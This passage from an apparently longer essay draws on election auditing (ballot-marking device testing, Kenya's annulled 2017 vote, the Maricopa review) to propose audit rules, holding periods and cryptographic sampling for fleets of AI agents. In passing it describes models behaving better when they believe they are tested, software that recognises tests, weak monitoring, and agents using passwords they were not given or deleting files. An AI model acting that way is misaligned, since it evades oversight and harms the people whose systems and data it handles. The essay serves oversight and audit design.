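| Reviewers misapplied the rules | Void until people review the sample again | Void |

A single violation that comes to light later does not belong in the table, because a claim of "fewer than 1%" allows for some.

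The company may not notice every change. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and an engineer can edit the standing instructions in a minute. The logging software should therefore record the exact model version, a fingerprint of the instructions, and the list of tools for every session. If the certificate lists the same details, anyone with access to the log can check whether the certificate still describes the agents in use.

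### Why testing beforehand is not enough

A company that has just changed its agents has no sessions with the new version to audit, so it will want to test the agents first. Election officials test voting equipment before an election by casting a known set of votes and checking the results, which is called logic and accuracy testing. *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (Walker, Bajaj and colleagues, 2022) found that every American state requires these tests, but that their rigour varies greatly.

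In *They may look and look, yet not see*, Stark and Xie (2019) argue that no practical amount of testing can show that ballot-marking devices, the touchscreens that print a voter's choices, worked on election day. If a device altered 1% of ballots at random, officials would need to cast 300 test votes to have a 95% chance of noticing, which would take about 25 hours on one device. A device can serve only about 140 voters a day, so running the same test during the election would leave no time for anyone to vote.

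Random errors are also easier to detect than malicious changes. Malicious software could be designed to alter votes only when a voter uses the audio interface, chooses a language other than English or takes more than ten minutes. Stark and Xie count about 6 million combinations of choices, settings and timing even for a tiny ballot with three contests, and 3.4 × 10⁴⁸ for a more realistic one.

*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) proposed testing some devices while the election is under way, which makes it harder for the software to detect a test. Stark and Xie reply that this helps only if the tests are unpredictable in every respect. If officials set certain machines aside or test on a schedule, an attacker can write software that recognises the tests and behaves correctly only during them, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests on its diesel cars.

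Officials could instead watch for an unusual number of voters asking for a new ballot. Stark and Xie calculate that if 7% of affected voters noticed the error and 0.5% of voters normally asked for a new ballot, officials would need about 451,000 voters to keep both false alarms and misses at 5% in a contest with a 1% margin. In 2020, more than two-thirds of the jurisdictions had fewer than 11,500 voters. If a test exposed a fault, the only remedy would be a new election, according to *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes*, an earlier version of the paper.

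Part of this argument applies at least as strongly to agents. People can give an agent far more kinds of tasks than a voter can give a touchscreen, and some models behave better when they believe someone is testing them. Voting devices have passed their tests and then failed in real elections without any attacker, and an agent can fail the same way in a situation its testers did not anticipate.

In other ways a company is better placed than election officials. It can run thousands of tests at once and, if its privacy rules allow, copy them from real sessions, whereas officials can't lawfully watch how people vote. Most importantly, an agent's log contains both the request and the actions that followed, while a misprinted ballot doesn't show what the voter chose on the screen. A company can therefore test a new version, give it a small share of the work, and audit those first sessions as a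 separate sealed period before giving it the rest.

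## Acting on a failed audit and convincing outsiders

An audit protects people only if someone acts on its findings. After a bad result, everyone involved has a reason to argue about what should happen next, so election law settles most of this before anyone votes.

### What election rules decide beforehand

Florida requires a machine recount if the margin is 0.5% or less. If the recount margin is 0.25% or less, people examine the ballots on which the machines found no vote or too many votes. In a risk-limiting audit, the risk limit determines when the sample grows and when a full count starts.

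Some states also specify who conducts the audit. In New Jersey, for example, the audit team must include an expert in statistics and an expert in auditing (Adler, 2022, *De-Weaponizing and Standardizing the Post-Election Audit*). Other rules determine who may observe it. The election result stays provisional until officials certify it, so if they discover before then that the wrong candidate was declared the winner, they don't have to remove anyone from office.

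These rules work only if the records are sound. Appel and Stark warn that if the paper records can't be trusted, a full hand count could replace the right winner with the wrong one. In that situation, a court usually has to decide whether to rerun the election.

### Kenya's annulled election

In August 2017, Kenya's electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54% to 45%, a lead of about 1.4 million votes. International observers had praised the voting. A Kenyan observer group's parallel vote tabulation also gave Kenyatta about 54%.

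Odinga's petition to the Supreme Court was mostly about records. Staff at each of nearly 41,000 polling stations were supposed to write their count on a form and send the commission the figures with a scanned image of the form. Officials in each of 290 constituencies then combined the counts on a second form. The commission declared the winner before it had all the polling station forms, and three days later it still could not supply them all. About a fifth of the constituency forms had no watermark. The court ordered the commission to let experts examine its computer logs under court supervision, but the commission gave them only part of what the order covered. The judges took this refusal as a reason to accept Odinga's claims about the computer system.

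On 1 September the judges annulled the election by four votes to two. The majority held that breaches this serious were enough to annul it, even though nobody had shown that they changed the winner. The dissenting judges replied that nobody had proved the votes were miscounted. Odinga boycotted the new election in October, and Kenyatta won 98% of the vote with a much lower turnout.

Judging by the parallel tabulation, the commission may well have named the right winner in August. It lost because it could not, or would not, produce the records that would have shown this. Audits of AI agents need a similar rule. If a company withholds logs that the auditor is entitled to see, the auditor should treat the company's claim as unconfirmed. The company should agree to this rule before the audit begins.

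### The Maricopa County review

The Republican-led Arizona Senate ordered its own review of the 2020 presidential election in Maricopa County, which Joe Biden had won by about 45,000 votes. It hired Cyber Ninjas, a company that appeared to have no election experience. According to Adler, state laws generally don't prevent this, and there is no formal way to tell a qualified election auditor from an unqualified one. Separately, the county had two federally accredited laboratories inspect its voting equipment, and they found no major problems.

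The Cyber Ninjas review had no accepted procedure. Jennifer Morrell, an expert on election audits, recalls in Adler (2023), *Towards Better Post-Election Audits*, that its plan kept changing. She argues that with an agreed standard, people could have pointed out that the plan did not meet it. The hand count, published in September 2021, gave Biden 99 more votes and Donald Trump 261 fewer than the official count. But the company's report also questioned tens of thousands of ballots, and many people who had doubted the election result still doubted it.

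No finding would have had an agreed consequence either. Biden had been president for eight months, and no rule tied any result in the report to a recount or a new vote. A company that asks a consultant to "take a look" at its agents, without deciding what result would count as a failure, is likely to end up in a similar argument.

Involving opponents in the audit can help. Monica Childers, another expert quoted by Adler, argues that a county party finds it very hard to reject a result when its own auditors took part. Some Colorado Republicans still refused to sign the 2026 results, but the objections in Boulder County concerned the choice of contests, the chain of custody and the software, not the reading of the ballots, in which both parties had taken part.

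### Rules for a fleet of agents

Without a full count to fall back on, an agent audit may confirm the claim, reject it, or run out of money before doing either. The company needs a rule for each outcome.

To reject a claim, the auditor can run the reversed bet described in the last section on the same sample. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1% of sessions contain a violation. With a stake of 4, three violations in the first 47 sessions would raise the score against the claim above 20. If the true rate were 1% or lower, the chance of that score ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%.

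The table shows one possible set of rules, which the company would publish before the auditor rolls the dice.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The score for the claim reaches 20 | The company releases any work it was holding, and the agents carry on |
| Neither score reaches 20 within 1,000 sessions | The sample grows to 3,000, and a person must approve every action that nobody can undo |
| Neither score reaches 20 within 3,000 sessions | The company treats the claim as false |
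| The score against the claim reaches 20 | The company suspends the permission or deployment involved and searches every session for similar violations |
| Reviewers find one violation that did serious harm | The company suspends that permission the same day, whatever the scores are |

If a company could carry on as normal after an inconclusive audit, it would have an incentive to pay for too few reviews. The third rule removes that incentive, but a company with a true violation rate just under 1% will sometimes have to suspend agents that met the standard.

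A suspension doesn't have to stop all work. If agents used passwords they weren't supposed to have, the company can block the affected accounts and let the agents continue with other tasks. Someone who doesn't depend on the agents' output should decide when to lift the suspension. Companies do sometimes accept this kind of delay. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after this year's incidents.

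After missing one of its hacking incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and notified everyone affected. A written rule would commit a company to both steps before it knew how embarrassing the findings might be.

The company should then undo what it can. It can restore deleted files if it kept backups the agents could not reach, and it can remove bad code. Replacing a leaked password stops further use of it but doesn't undo anything already done with it, and nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. Anthropic's August risk report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. A company needs to intervene before an irreversible action takes effect.

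### When a holding period is worth the delay

A holding period keeps an action provisional, as certification does for an election result. The agent prepares a payment or a deletion, but ordinary software waits for a fixed time before carrying it out, so that a person can check it. Holding everything would make the agents much less useful. A hold pays for itself when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches the harm in time, *L* is the loss avoided and *c* is the cost of the delay and the review.

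The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose agents pay a company's suppliers, and reviewers catch half of the fraudulent payments they check. Each check takes fifteen minutes and costs $15.

| | Payment to a known account | Payment to a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Share that are fraudulent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Average loss avoided by a hold | $0.25 | $50 |
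| Cost of one day's delay | $2 | $5 |
| Cost of delay and review | $17 | $20 |

The company should hold payments to new accounts and release payments to known ones. It doesn't need a precise fraud rate for the known accounts. Even if an audit had ruled out only rates above 1 in 1,000, a hold would save at most $2.50 per payment on average, far less than the $17 it costs.

Rare disasters are harder to judge this way. Suppose an agent wants to delete a database, a wrong deletion would cost $10 million, and a hold again costs $17. The hold pays for itself if more than about 1 deletion in 300,000 is wrong. To show that the true rate is lower, people would need to review nearly 900,000 deletions and find none wrong. A sample that large is impractical, so the company has to decide from the size of the possible loss, and $17 is a small amount to pay for protection against losing $10 million.

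Delay can also do harm, for example when intruders are already using the security flaw that a repair would fix. The company should list such exceptions in advance and name who can approve them, or staff will be tempted to call everything urgent.

### Evidence the losing side can check

Even good rules won't persuade people who doubt that the company followed them. The principle of evidence-based elections, which Appel and Stark explain, addresses the same problem by requiring officials to find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they did. The losing side must be able to check that evidence, since the winner's supporters rarely need persuading.

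"Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters" describes two properties that a voting system needs. A system is contestable if it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy whenever a fault changes the outcome. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that the reported outcome is right whenever it is, despite any faults in the software.

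Appel and Stark argue that ballot-marking devices have neither property, partly because a voter who notices a misprint can't prove what they touched on the screen. A customer whose agent deleted the wrong files may be in a similar position. The customer knows something went wrong, but the company may hold the only complete log.

For AI agents, the equivalent of an election's losing side is anyone with a reason to doubt the company's claim, such as customers, regulators or people whose data an agent handled. They can't read the sampled sessions or watch someone draw the sample. GovAI found that they can't judge the monitors from published figures either. They mostly depend on a few outside evaluators whom the company lets in.

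### What METR could and could not show

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much this access matters. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

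METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so the public at least learned that the missing examples mattered. But readers still can't see the examples to judge whether METR interpreted them correctly.

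In November, readers had even less evidence by which to judge METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Election auditors who can't find a ballot count it against the reported winner. Readers can't apply that rule mechanically to redactions, which may hide good news, but they have reason to trust a conclusion less when they can't examine most of the evidence for it.

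METR had much more information than for the October review, when it saw only the risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under the new terms. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories defined beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks those examiners' legal powers.

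Outsiders occasionally hold the original evidence. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests in July, so it had the transcripts and could publish its findings before the developer did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside an independent report. The institute was in much the same position as Venezuela's opposition witnesses, who had their own copies of the tally sheets, but nobody outside a company has such copies of its internal sessions.

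### Should evaluators publish a verdict or the evidence?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine the leading AI developers as financial auditors examine other companies. They argue that publishing more information can't be enough, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. The company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report.

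Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is a time-limited audit of a particular system and matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more of the company's confidential information, rely less on its statements and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. To keep companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, the proposal calls for standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

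Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks talk of verification is premature. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks evaluators should investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators and other companies copy methods that work.

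The disagreement is partly about how precise the claims are. An auditor can verify a statement like "fewer than 1% of October's sessions contained a violation", and a short public report may be enough if the method is sound. A statement that the overall risk is low depends on many separate judgements, and the October review supports Cotra's view that readers need to see the basis for them. Without accepted standards or trusted auditors, even a count that favoured Biden didn't end the dispute in Maricopa.

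### Checking an audit without publishing the records

Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Sessions can contain customers' private emails or medical records. A detailed account of what the monitors miss would help attackers, and perhaps misbehaving agents. Anthropic also mentions commercially sensitive information, such as details of its computing power and training. But secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell why a company is withholding something.

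Election officials have to protect the secret ballot, and they still let the public check a great deal. A company could combine the public dice with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the records without revealing them:

1. The company adds a long random number to each session and computes a fingerprint of the two together. Without the random number, someone could guess the text of a short session and test the guess.
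2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. It publishes that final fingerprint and the number of sessions.
3. Someone rolls dice in public to produce the seed, and anyone can calculate which session numbers it selects.
4. Reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement and receive only the selected sessions. For each one, they also receive the fingerprints they need to recompute the published one. With 50 million sessions, that takes 26.
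5. They publish the session numbers, their verdicts and the score, but not the text.

Anyone can then check that the company did not steer the sample, and the reviewers can check that nobody changed the selected sessions after the commitment. If the number of sessions is commercially sensitive, the company can hide it by adding blank records, which the reviewers skip. The public still has to trust the reviewers' verdicts, but would have more reason to if the company chose one reviewer and its critics chose another, as Colorado pairs a Democrat with a Republican.

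The commitment can't reveal a session that the company left out before computing the fingerprints, but customers could help detect the omission. Some experimental voting systems give each voter a coded receipt for checking that their ballot is on the published list. A company could give customers a similar receipt for each session. The customer's software could check it automatically, which would avoid the problem of voters who don't read their printouts. Internal sessions have no customer, so an evaluator would need to compare the list with the billing meter.

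These techniques work for a precise claim about a fixed list of sessions. They would not have helped much with the evidence Anthropic redacted in November. METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A fingerprint could show that nobody had altered the evidence, but readers would have to see the evidence itself to judge what it meant.
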